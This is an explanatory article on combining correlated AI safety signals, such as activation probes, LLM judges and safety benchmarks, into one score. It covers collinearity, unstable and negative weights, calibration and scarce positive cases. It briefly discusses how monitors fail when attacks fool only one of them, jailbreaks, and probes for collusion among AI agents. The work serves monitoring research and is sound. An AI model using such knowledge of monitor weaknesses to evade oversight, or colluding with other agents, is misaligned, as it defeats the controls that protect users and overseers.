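# Combining correlated AI safety metrics into one score: unstable weights, regularization and calibration

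## What is combined, and what the weights are for

Developers and evaluators of AI systems often have several measurements relevant to the same safety question. They may run a model through half a dozen benchmarks, or use two or three monitors on the same conversations, and then give each score a weight and combine them into a single number to guide decisions. Sometimes the scores largely repeat one another, so that a weighted sum of some closely predicts another. This is called multicollinearity, or collinearity for short. The combined score may still work well, but its weights become hard to estimate precisely and easy to misread.

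Suppose two monitors score the same transcripts (records of exchanges between a user and a model) for signs of harm and agree on nearly all of them. An operator who wants one probability of harm for each transcript must decide how much weight to give each monitor. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a system that guards Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first monitor uses little compute, scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a second monitor that uses more. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the first monitor's score plus 0.45 times the second's. The system flagged 0.05% of queries in production traffic in December 2025.

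Other weights might have worked about as well. In experiments on an earlier model, Cunningham and colleagues searched for the split that let the fewest attacks through, using about 7,000 exchanges from people they had recruited to attack the system. An even split did almost as well as the best one. They chose and evaluated the best split on the same exchanges, which slightly overstates how well it did. Combining two monitors of the same type brought only modest gains, and their scores were also more correlated.

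### The signals

A signal here is any score used as evidence about safety. Most signals come from benchmarks, probes, or a second AI model acting as a monitor or judge.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for marking the answers, and its score describes a whole model. HarmBench, for example, consists of harmful requests, and a model earns a point for each one it refuses. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. Some of these test whether a model refuses harmful requests, one tests truthfulness, and one, OR-Bench-Hard, tests whether a model wrongly refuses requests that only look harmful.

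A probe is a small classifier that scores a single piece of text using the monitored model's activations, the numbers the model's layers compute as it processes the text. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version as a small logistic regression or neural network with a threshold, above which a score can trigger a safeguard. A recent example, the Iris Cyber Probe from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026), gives a harm score between 0 and 1 after every token (a word or piece of a word). With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text.

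That competitor is an example of the remaining kind of signal, the score a second language model gives after reading the transcript. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared how likely the model was to continue by calling the interaction high-stakes or low-stakes, and converted the relative likelihoods into a probability. The prompted Gemini classifiers of Kramár and colleagues returned only yes or no. Signals about the same transcript may therefore be probabilities, ratings or yes-or-no verdicts, and they need some preparation before they can be added up.

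### From several scores to one probability

The usual preparation is to standardize each signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. If a monitor's ratings have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, a rating of 50 becomes 3. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a study of probes for secret cooperation among AI agents, takes the mean and standard deviation from innocent messages only, so a score of 3 means three standard deviations above the average innocent message. Without a common scale, weights depend on units. Equal weights on a 0–100 rating and a 0–1 probability, for example, would in effect ignore the probability. McKenzie and colleagues, who averaged a probe's score and a language model's score with equal weights, state that this assumes comparable scales.

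Correlation measures how closely two signals move together. It is the average product of their standardized scores and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose one monitor gives four transcripts the standardized scores −1, −1, 1 and 1. If a second monitor gives the same scores, every product is 1, so the correlation is 1. If it gives −1, 1, −1 and 1 instead, the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, and the correlation is 0. Among the models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, estimated ability on HarmBench had a correlation of 0.89 with estimated ability on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusal. The square of the correlation gives the share of variance explained, so a linear fit on one set of abilities would account for about 79% of the variance in the other.

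Two signals can be highly correlated because both are accurate, because they make the same mistakes, or partly for both reasons. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges that were all wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different type of automated judge, and there too the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels.

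A weighted sum multiplies each signal by its weight, adds the products, and usually adds a constant called the intercept. The weights can be fixed in advance or fitted to data. Fitting requires a target, which is the outcome the combined score is supposed to predict. When the target is a quantity, the standard method is least squares, which picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Suppose three transcripts have standardized scores of −1, 0 and 1, and human raters put their severity at 2, 4 and 9. The least-squares line has an intercept of 5 and a weight of 3.5. It predicts severities of 1.5, 5 and 8.5, for a total squared error of 1.5.

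In safety monitoring, the target is more often a yes-or-no label, such as whether an exchange was harmful, and a straight line can predict a probability below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by setting the weighted sum equal to the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, and the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 20% to −1.39, 80% to 1.39, and 99% to 4.60. Any weighted sum then converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable.

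The weights 0.55 and 0.45 in Anthropic's system apply to log-odds. If the probe outputs log-odds of 2 (a probability of 88%) and the second monitor outputs log-odds of 1 (73%), the combination is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.55, or 82%. These weights sum to 1, so the result is an average and always lies between the two inputs. Logistic regression does not have this restriction, so it may give both monitors large weights or give one of them a negative weight.

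The resulting 82% can be taken at face value only if the score is calibrated. A score is calibrated if, among the cases that receive probability *r*, a share *r* turn out positive. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* writes this as P[Y = 1 | S = r] = r, where S is the score and Y the outcome. Calibration differs from discrimination, the ability to give positive cases higher scores than negative ones. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, illustrate the difference with two scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease. The two discriminated almost equally well among two million British patients, but one was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the calibrated score would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other 206.

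Papers on monitoring often use "calibrated" in another sense. When Cunningham and colleagues calibrate a classifier to a refusal rate of 0.1%, they choose a threshold that flags one in a thousand harmless exchanges. A monitor can meet that standard even if its stated probabilities are badly off. Inaccurate probabilities may not matter for blocking traffic, but they matter a good deal to anyone who wants to weigh the chance of harm against the cost of a human review.

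### Three uses of a combined score

Shmueli (2011) argues in *To Explain or to Predict?* that researchers commonly conflate explanation with prediction and assume that a model good at one must be good at the other. The same confusion is a risk with combined safety scores, which people use to predict a target, to learn which signal matters, and to rank models. Overlap among the signals causes different problems for each use.

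Unstable weights do the least harm when the score is used only for prediction. If two monitors both put out log-odds of 2, then weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. As long as the monitors agree, an operator who only needs the probability has little reason to care which weights the fitting procedure found. The weights become a problem when the monitors disagree, for instance because a new style of attack fools only one of them. If the first monitor puts out 4 and the second 0, the first pair of weights gives 3.6, a probability of 97%, and the second pair gives 0.4, or 60%. When such disagreements are rare in the data, the data provide little evidence about which answer to believe.

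Unstable weights are a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to interpret the weights themselves, perhaps to decide which monitor to improve or switch off. When signals overlap heavily, fitted weights can change greatly from one sample to the next, and a small weight may mean only that another signal already supplies the same information. Even in Anthropic's system, whose two monitors overlap less than two of the same type would, it would be rash to conclude that the probe is the better monitor because its weight is 0.55 and the other's is 0.45. A better way to assess a single monitor is to remove it and measure how much worse the predictions get.

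Even without sampling error, the ranking of two models can depend on how their benchmark scores are combined. Suppose an evaluator averages four benchmarks, three of which test refusal of harmful requests in much the same way, while the fourth tests willingness to answer harmless ones. Model A scores 0.9 on each refusal test and 0.3 on the fourth; model B scores 0.7 on each refusal test and 0.8 on the fourth. The plain average puts A ahead, 0.75 to 0.725. If the evaluator first merges the three near-duplicates and then gives the two behaviours equal weight, B leads by 0.75 to 0.60. Both calculations could be described as using equal weights. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise object that unweighted averages of real benchmarks count similar tests several times and let a model raise its safety score by refusing indiscriminately. More data would not settle whether A or B should rank higher,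 because that depends on what the score ought to reward.

### Rows of models and rows of transcripts

How much data can help in setting the weights depends on what each row represents. In benchmark data, each row is a model, and there are never very many. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their study of 192 models as the largest of its kind, but only 134 of those models had complete enough scores for the analysis of how the benchmarks relate. The rows are also not independent. Of the 192 models, 36 came from a single developer, Alibaba, and models from the same family tend to share training data and methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would.

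A benchmark study that does have a target may be even smaller. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in actual use. As one baseline, they fitted a least-squares line for each category of misbehaviour, on a logarithmic scale, to predict the rate observed after release from OpenAI's existing scores on deliberately difficult prompts. They had three earlier models to fit it on. Fitting a slope and an intercept to three points leaves one degree of freedom. Adding a second signal would have left none, and the fit would have looked perfect whatever the data contained. For extremism, all three models had no failures on the difficult prompts, so the scores could not be used to distinguish them.

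With monitors and probes, each row is a transcript or part of one, and rows are plentiful. Alfano and colleagues trained on over a million labelled passages. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) combines several probes for harmful behaviour by AI agents, and in one of its tests each round of training had about 7,900 trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task). But positives, the rows in which harm occurs, are scarce. Williams and colleagues found violations of the self-harm policy in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, or about 26 cases in a sample of about 700,000.

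Twenty-six positives are too few to estimate many weights. An old rule of thumb in medical statistics is ten positives per signal, which would allow two signals. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) notes that the rule does not account for the strength of the signals or the correlations among them, and that researchers have found five per signal adequate when the signals overlap only weakly and the fit penalizes large weights. Monitors that nearly always agree overlap strongly, so even ten per signal may be too few for them. Checking calibration requires still more positives. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. At 3.7 positives per 100,000 responses, collecting 200 would take about 5.4 million responses.

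Researchers get around the shortage of positives by generating them or sampling them more heavily. Alfano and colleagues had an automated attacker generate harmful sessions, and McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the examples were high-stakes. Researchers can then fit weights and compare monitors, but probabilities learned from data that is half positives will be far too high on data with almost none. At this scale, the labels usually come from AI models too. Both of these studies relied on such labels, as did Williams and colleagues. If the labeling model tends to miss the same cases as one of the monitors, that monitor will look more accurate than it is, and fitting will give it a larger weight.

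Weights can still be fitted to a flawed target, but evaluators who combine benchmarks often have no agreed target at all. There is no accepted measurement of how safe each of 134 models is, so a weighted sum of their scores can't be checked against one. Without a target, least squares has no errors to reduce and logistic regression has no labels to match. Correlations among the benchmarks can show what the tests have in common, but not how much it should count. The evaluator therefore has to choose the weights, even if the choice is to leave them all equal.

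## Why overlapping signals make fitted weights unstable

When a target exists, each fitted weight measures how the target changes when one signal rises and the others stay the same. If two monitors nearly always rise and fall together, the data contain very few cases where one changes without the other. The weights are unstable because they depend heavily on those few cases.

### The sampling variance of a weight

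We can derive how unstable the weights are for least squares. Suppose *n* transcripts each have several standardized signals and a severity rating, with the mean rating subtracted so that no intercept is needed. Let X be the table of signals, with a row per transcript and a column per signal, and let y be the list of ratings. Assume that y = Xw + ε, where w contains the true weights and ε is noise, the part of the ratings that the signals do not account for. Assume also that the noise has variance σ², is independent across transcripts, and is unrelated to the signals.

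The least-squares weights are ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Substituting Xw + ε for y gives ŵ = w + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, so the fitted weights equal the true ones plus an error that comes from the noise. That error has covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. For standardized signals, XᵀX is *n* times C, the matrix of correlations among the signals, which leads to the standard formula:

Cov(ŵ) = (σ²/n) C⁻¹

The diagonal of this matrix holds the sampling variance of each weight, and the other entries hold the covariances between weights. Noise and sample size enter through σ²/n, and overlap enters only through C⁻¹. With real data, the weights usually vary more than the formula predicts. If the true relation is not linear, chance variation in the signals adds a second source of error, and *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula then gives a lower bound.

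The diagonal entries of C⁻¹ are the variance inflation factors (VIFs). Each one equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a signal's variance that a least-squares fit on all the other signals explains. Subtracting that fit from the signal leaves a remainder with variance 1 − R², and only this remainder can be used to estimate what the signal adds. The estimated weight therefore has variance σ²/(n(1 − R²)), which is the variance it would have with no overlap, σ²/n, multiplied by the VIF.

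R² uses all the other signals at once, so it can reveal overlap that pairwise correlations miss. Suppose a probe and a judge are uncorrelated, and a third score is their average. The third score correlates at only 0.71 with each of them, but the two together predict it perfectly, so its VIF is infinite and least squares has no unique solution.

### A probe and a judge that nearly agree

Suppose a probe's scores and a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.95, and 100 transcripts have ratings. The noise variance is 1 and both true weights are 0.3. Each signal explains 0.95² = 90.25% of the other's variance, so the VIF is 1/0.0975, or 10.3. The standard error of each weight, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of 10.3/100, which is 0.32. With uncorrelated signals it would be 0.10. Reaching 0.10 without reducing the overlap would take about 1,026 transcripts.

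The errors in the two weights have a correlation of −0.95, so a sample that makes the probe's weight too large usually makes the judge's too small by nearly the same amount. The sum of the weights therefore has a standard error of only 0.10, while their difference has one of 0.63. This means the data are enough to estimate the sum quite precisely, at about 0.6, but provide very little information about how to divide it between the probe and the judge. Each weight has a 17% chance of being negative. Both are almost never negative in the same sample, because their sum would have to be six standard errors too low, so about 35% of samples give one negative weight.

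Significance tests on such data are confusing. On average each weight lies less than one standard error above zero, so an evaluator who tests them separately will often find no evidence that either monitor is useful, even though the sum of the weights lies about six standard errors above zero. *Where's Waldo?* (Friendly and Kwan, 2009), an article about displaying collinearity, gives a real example using data on 406 cars. Six properties of the cars explained 81% of the variance in fuel economy, but only two, the car's weight and its model year, had fitted weights clearly different from zero. Engine size, with a VIF of 20.2, received a small positive weight, as if larger engines saved fuel.

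### Reading the example through its eigenvalues

A correlation matrix can always be split into uncorrelated directions, each with its own variance, called an eigenvalue. With two signals, one direction is the sum of the scores divided by √2, with variance 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, and the other is their difference divided by √2, with variance 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Nearly all the variation among the transcripts lies along the sum because the two scores seldom differ by much.

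The sampling variance of the weights along a direction with eigenvalue λ is σ²/(nλ). In the example, this is 0.005 along the sum and 0.2 along the difference, 39 times as much. A signal's VIF is the sum of 1/λ over all directions, weighted by the signal's share in each. For the probe it is 0.5/1.95 + 0.5/0.05 = 0.26 + 10, so nearly all the inflation comes from the small eigenvalue.

The eigenvalues also explain why bad weights can predict well. A weight error along any one direction adds λ times its square to the average squared prediction error. Suppose the fit returns 0.7 for the probe and −0.1 for the judge when both should be 0.3. This error lies entirely along the difference direction, so the average squared prediction error rises only from 1 to 1.016. If the fit returned 0.7 for both, it would rise to 1.62. Sharma and colleagues borrow a term from physics and call the directions with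 small eigenvalues "soft modes", because the weights can move far along them while barely increasing the prediction error.

We can use the same arithmetic to see which new data would help. Over the 100 transcripts, the squared values along the difference direction sum to 100 × 0.05 = 5. A single transcript on which the probe and the judge differ by two standard deviations adds 2 to that sum. Three such transcripts would reduce the standard error of the difference between the weights from 0.63 to 0.43, provided the same true weights apply to them. Such transcripts rarely occur by chance when the correlation is 0.95, so somebody has to search for them deliberately, for instance by attacking one monitor at a time.

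### Where the cut-offs come from

Another common measure of overlap is the condition number, the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. In the example it is √(1.95/0.05) = 6.2. Without the square root it would be 39, so it matters which version a cut-off refers to. Friendly and Kwan report conventions for the square-root version that go back to the economist David Belsley: values from 10 to 30 call for caution, values above 30 mean trouble, and values above 100 may be disastrous for estimation. The usual cut-off for the VIF is 10.

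The two rules give different results. In the table below, only the correlation changes, while the noise variance, sample size and true weights are the same as in the example.

| Correlation between the signals | VIF | Condition number | Standard error of each weight | Samples with a negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.3% |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.12 | 0.9% |
| 0.80 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.17 | 7% |
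| 0.89 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.22 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 0.32 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 25.3 | 9.9 | 0.50 | 55% |
| 0.998 | 250 | 32 | 1.58 | 85% |

At a correlation of 0.95, the VIF is above its cut-off, but the condition number is well below 10. The condition number does not pass 30 until the correlation reaches about 0.998, when the VIF is over 200. The weights do not suddenly become unstable at either cut-off. The correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities corresponds to a VIF of 4.8, which is below most cut-offs, but in this example one weight would still have the wrong sign in 17% of samples.

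With more than two signals, collinearity can be serious even when no pairwise correlation looks alarming. In *multiColl*, a guide to software for detecting collinearity, Salmerón, García and García (2019) note that a correlation of about 0.95 between two signals corresponds to a VIF of 10. In their analysis of three kinds of income in the United States between 1936 and 1952, the highest pairwise correlation is 0.943, just below that level, but wage income has a VIF of 12.3.

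The condition number also depends on how the analyst prepares the data. In another example, on Dutch textile consumption, Salmerón and colleagues get a condition number of 24 without the intercept and 53 with it, although the VIFs of income and price are both 1.03. Average income barely changed over the period, so the income column is nearly a multiple of the column of ones that represents the intercept. Subtracting the means removes this kind of overlap, so it makes sense to standardize safety signals first and compute the condition number from their correlations.

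O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, traces the VIF rules to textbooks and manuals that propose cut-offs from 4 up to 30. The passages he quotes state the number with little or no argument for it. His main objection is that the precision of a weight also depends on the sample size, the spread of the signal, and the share of the target's variance that the signals explain. He compares two hypothetical regressions. The first has a VIF of 1.25, 100 cases, and signals that explain 40% of the variance in the target. The second has a VIF of 40, 1,585 cases, and signals that explain 95%. The weight in the second regression has only a sixth of the sampling variance of the weight in the first.

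O'Brien also cites the economist Arthur Goldberger, who suspected that textbooks neglect small samples because the problem lacks an impressive name, and jokingly proposed "micronumerosity". Sample sizes in AI evaluation vary enough to determine whether a weight is stable. With a noise variance of 1 and a VIF of 40, a million labelled passages would give a weight a standard error of 0.006. The 134 models analysed by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would give a standard error of 0.55 if they had a target to fit.

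A low VIF does not guarantee sound weights either. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) argues that a VIF below some threshold cannot logically rule out false positives caused by collinearity. *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (2025) extends O'Brien's warning to specification error (when the fitted equation leaves something out or has the wrong form).

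Flawed labels can cause this. Suppose an AI model supplies the severity ratings and shares a few of the probe's mistakes, so that its errors have a covariance of 0.02 with the probe and none with the judge. If the probe and the judge have a correlation of 0.8, the VIF is only 2.8, but the fitted weights tend towards 0.36 and 0.26 instead of 0.3 each. With 100,000 transcripts, the gap between the two weights is ten standard errors, and an evaluator would report with great confidence that the probe deserves more weight. At a correlation of 0.95, the same flaw would push the weights to 0.51 and 0.11. Overlap magnifies both systematic and random errors, but more data reduce only the random ones.

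### When a negative weight is correct

If a monitor tends to give harmful transcripts higher scores, a negative weight on it looks like a mistake. In the example it was one, since both true weights were 0.3. But the best possible weight can also be negative. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, give the formula for two standardized signals and a standardized target. Applied to the probe, it is

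w(probe) = (r(probe) − r × r(judge)) / (1 − r²)

where r(probe) and r(judge) are the correlations of the two signals with the target, and r is their correlation with each other. The judge's weight follows from swapping the two names.

Suppose the probe's correlation with the target is 0.50, the judge's is 0.60, and their correlation with each other is again 0.95. The probe's weight is (0.50 − 0.57)/0.0975 = −0.72, and the judge's is (0.60 − 0.475)/0.0975 = 1.28. If these are the true population correlations, the negative weight is not due to sampling error. Including the probe raises the explained variance from 36%, which the judge achieves alone, to 41%. Nickerson and Brown also state that the weaker signal gets a negative weight whenever the correlation between the signals exceeds the ratio of their correlations with the target, which here is 0.50/0.60 = 0.83.

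The weights end up far apart because one eigenvalue is small. The sum of the weights is the sum of the two signals' correlations with the target divided by the large eigenvalue, 1.10/1.95 = 0.56. The difference between the weights is the modest difference between those correlations divided by the small eigenvalue, 0.10/0.05 = 2.

Small changes in the correlations can therefore change the weights a great deal. If the probe's correlation with the target were 0.57 instead of 0.50, and the judge's stayed the same, the probe's weight would be exactly 0 and the judge's would be 0.60. Chance would rarely produce that change in a sample of 100, even though a correlation of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.075, because when two signals are near-copies, a sample that raises one signal's correlation with the target usually raises the other's too. The weight of −0.72 has a standard error of about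 0.25, which puts it nearly three standard errors below zero, so an evaluator who found it in 100 cases would have fairly good evidence that it was truly negative. However, a change in who writes the labels could easily shift one correlation by 0.07 and leave the other alone.

A correct negative weight usually means that one signal is cancelling noise in another, which statisticians call suppression. Suppose a judge's rating reflects how harmful a transcript is but also rises with the transcript's length, which is unrelated to harm. A short transcript with a harm level of 3 and a length effect of 1 gets a rating of 4. So does a long transcript with a harm level of 1 and a length effect of 3. The rating alone cannot separate them, but subtracting the length effect recovers 3 and 1, so length gets a weight of −1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*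 (2025) uses the same construction to show that reading weights as importance is misleading, because the informative signal and the irrelevant one get weights of equal size.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will still use age to correct the blood pressure reading. The paper also calculates the size of this correction for two signals with correlated noise, only one of which carries information about the target. If the noise is equally strong in both and has a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier gives the uninformative signal −0.8 times the weight of the informative one. If the uninformative signal's noise has a smaller spread, its weight can be even larger in magnitude.

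The probe plays a similar role in the example with correlations of 0.50 and 0.60. It closely resembles the judge but tracks harm less well than the judge does, so much of what they share is unrelated to harm, and subtracting some of the probe's score removes it. Transcripts with high probe scores are still more harmful on average. The weight of −0.72 means only that, among transcripts with the *same* judge score, those with higher probe scores tend to be less harmful. An evaluator who automatically sets negative weights to zero would lose that information.

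### Instability in real data

Sharma and colleagues measured these effects in two physics datasets with far more rows than most safety evaluations have. One dataset describes 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features, and the target is the temperature below which a material loses its electrical resistance. Eighty of the features are summary statistics, ten for each of eight properties. For atomic mass, for example, they include the mean, the geometric mean and the range within the compound. The other dataset covers 40,000 particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid. Its 60 features are six local properties averaged over ten distances, and the target is how far each particle moves. Both sets of features contain many near-duplicates, much like a collection of benchmarks that test refusal in slightly different ways.

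They first drew 500 bootstrap samples (random samples of the available rows), each with ten rows per feature, or 810 rows for the superconductors and 600 for the liquid. Predictions were good at this size, but the weights varied so much from sample to sample that their standard deviations were often at least as large as their means. Evaluators generally have only one sample, and they could not have told from one of these which features mattered.

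With 200 rows per feature, the swings became much smaller. The fit explained 73.5% of the variance in held-out superconductor data and 73.8% in the training data. For the liquid, the figures were 73.9% and 74.1%, so there was practically no overfitting in either case. The weights still made little physical sense. The mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses are almost the same quantity, and both correlate with the target in the same direction, yet their weights had opposite signs. The weighted mean of the atomic radius, whose VIF is around 10,000, had one of the largest weights in the superconductor data.

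These opposite signs arise for the same reason as the −0.72 and 1.28 above. Slightly different correlations with the target, divided by a very small eigenvalue, give widely different weights, and a larger sample only estimates those weights more precisely. A companion paper on the liquid, *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (Sharma et al., 2026), distinguishes swings between samples, which shrink as data accumulate, from alternating signs among similar features, which do not. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, reduces both but adds bias.

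The superconductor data also show that the condition number has little to do with predictive accuracy. The largest eigenvalue is 31.5 and the smallest is about 0.00005, so the condition number, which is the square root of their ratio, is roughly 800. That is eight times the level considered disastrous under Belsley's convention. The individual weights were indeed that unreliable, but the predictions were fine.

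### Logistic regression and rare positives

The covariance formula carries over to logistic regression, except that rows no longer contribute equally to the precision of the weights, as they do in least squares. A row with predicted probability *p* contributes in proportion to p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. In reasonably large samples, the covariance of the fitted weights is approximately the inverse of the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over all rows, where x is the row's list of signals.

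If the signals are weak enough that *p* is nearly the same for every row, this simplifies to C⁻¹/(np(1 − p)), which has the same inverse correlation matrix. The VIF therefore has the same meaning, and 1/(p(1 − p)) replaces the noise variance. When half the cases are positive, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so 100 rows would give each weight a standard error of 0.20 for uncorrelated signals and 0.64 for two signals with a correlation of 0.95.

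When positives are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so np(1 − p) is approximately the number of positives, however many negatives there are. For fitting weights, the GPT-5.4 sample from Williams and colleagues, with about 26 self-harm violations, would be about as informative as 104 responses of which half were violations. If two monitors had a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each weight would be √(10.3/26) = 0.63, and a fitted weight of 1 would have a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 2.2. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take about 1,026 violations, or roughly 28 million responses at the observed rate.

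These figures are rough. When signals are strong, *p* varies a lot from row to row, and the rows where the outcome is uncertain count most. The overlap among those rows is therefore what matters, and it can differ a lot from the overlap in the full sample. An ordinary VIF doesn't account for this, but people apply the usual cut-offs to logistic regression too. For example, O'Brien quotes a rule from a logistic regression textbook that a VIF above 5 is a cause for concern.

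The fit can also fail when there are very few positives. If some weighted sum of the signals happens to score every positive above every negative, scaling up its weights always makes the observed labels more probable, so the fit has no finite solution. This is more likely with more signals and fewer positives.

### If only prediction matters

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in their companion paper that machine-learning researchers typically do not worry much about collinearity, because they care about predictive accuracy. For prediction, this is largely justified. Along each direction, the sampling variance of the weights is σ²/(nλ), and each unit of squared error in the weights adds λ to the squared prediction error. The eigenvalue λ cancels, so every direction adds σ²/n to the squared prediction error on average, whether its eigenvalue is 1.95 or 0.05. Fitting two weights on 100 transcripts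 therefore adds about 0.02 on average, whether the signals are near-duplicates or uncorrelated.

The cancellation works only if new cases have the same correlations as the old ones. Willis and Perlack (1978) set this condition in *Multicollinearity*, a guide for applied economists, when they say that collinearity is less serious for prediction. Attacks that fool only the probe or only the judge would lower the correlation between them. If it fell from 0.95 to 0 after deployment, the expected loss from errors in the weights would rise from 0.02 to 0.21.

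People who at first care only about prediction may later use the weights to decide which signals to keep. Willis and Perlack warn that investigators sometimes drop a variable because its weight is not statistically significant, when the sample was unable to show its influence. In the example, dropping the judge and refitting with the probe alone would give an expected loss of about 0.019, slightly less than the 0.02 for keeping both. On data like the 100 transcripts, an operator would see no harm from switching off the judge, or from switching off the probe instead, because the sample contains almost no transcripts on which the two disagree.

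## Measuring how much a set of signals overlaps

An evaluator can measure overlap before fitting any weights, and even without a target, because overlap depends only on the signals. The evaluator first checks that every score points the same way, then computes the correlations with intervals, computes the correlation matrix's eigenvalues, and tests how many of them are larger than expected by chance. Most of the large published examples use benchmarks of general ability, which have scores for far more models than safety benchmarks do, but the calculations are the same.

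### Checking the direction of every score

Some scores rise when a model is safer and others fall. AgentHarm, for example, gives an AI agent harmful multi-step tasks, and its raw score rises as the agent completes more of them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentHarm and three other agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models, and subtracted scores like this one from 1 so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

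Without this step, a correlation of 0.8 would appear as −0.8 and look like a trade-off. Averaging the two scores would then largely cancel them out. The later steps would not reveal the mistake, because reversing a signal doesn't change the eigenvalues or the VIFs.

A score can also reward the wrong behaviour even when higher values are correctly treated as better. R-Judge asks a model whether stored records of agents' work are safe or unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on F1, the benchmark's official metric, and beat five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. For comparisons with other benchmarks, they mainly used specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly identifies as safe. A model that always answered "safe" would get a perfect specificity score, so they repeated their main comparisons with other metrics.

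### Correlations and their intervals

Benchmark studies often report Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation computed on the models' ranks instead of their scores. It depends only on the order of the models, so it is unaffected if one benchmark is harder than another or spreads its scores more widely.

With few models, either kind of correlation can be very inaccurate. On the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of −0.64. Models that were better at recognising harmless records seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks. When the panel grew to 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

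A standard approximation gives the uncertainty. It converts the correlation *r* to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for *n* independent models, and then converts the ends of the interval back. For −0.64 and seven models, the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to 0.22. For +0.02 and 18 models, it runs from −0.45 to 0.48, so even the larger panel leaves room for a moderate correlation in either direction. (The intervals should be slightly wider for rank correlations.)

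| Number of models | 95% interval if the observed correlation is 0.5 | 95% interval if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 | 0.46 to 0.99 |
| 18 | 0.04 to 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 51 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 134 | 0.36 to 0.62 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| 4,576 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.89 to 0.91 |

Eighteen models are therefore enough to recognise near-duplicate metrics but not to tell weak overlap from strong. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, and in a quarter of these sets the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was at least 0.5 in absolute value. Two unrelated scores would reach that level about as often with seven models.

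The formula assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same family are not. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families.

One remedy is to resample whole families or developers. The evaluator draws developers at random with replacement, includes all the models from each, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Wang and colleagues did this for AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals). After adjustment for general knowledge, the correlation over 19 models was 0.72, and resampling their eight developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The approximation for independent models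 would give roughly 0.38 to 0.89. There are only 6,435 distinct resamples of eight developers, so a computer can go through all of them, but an interval based on so few developers is rough.

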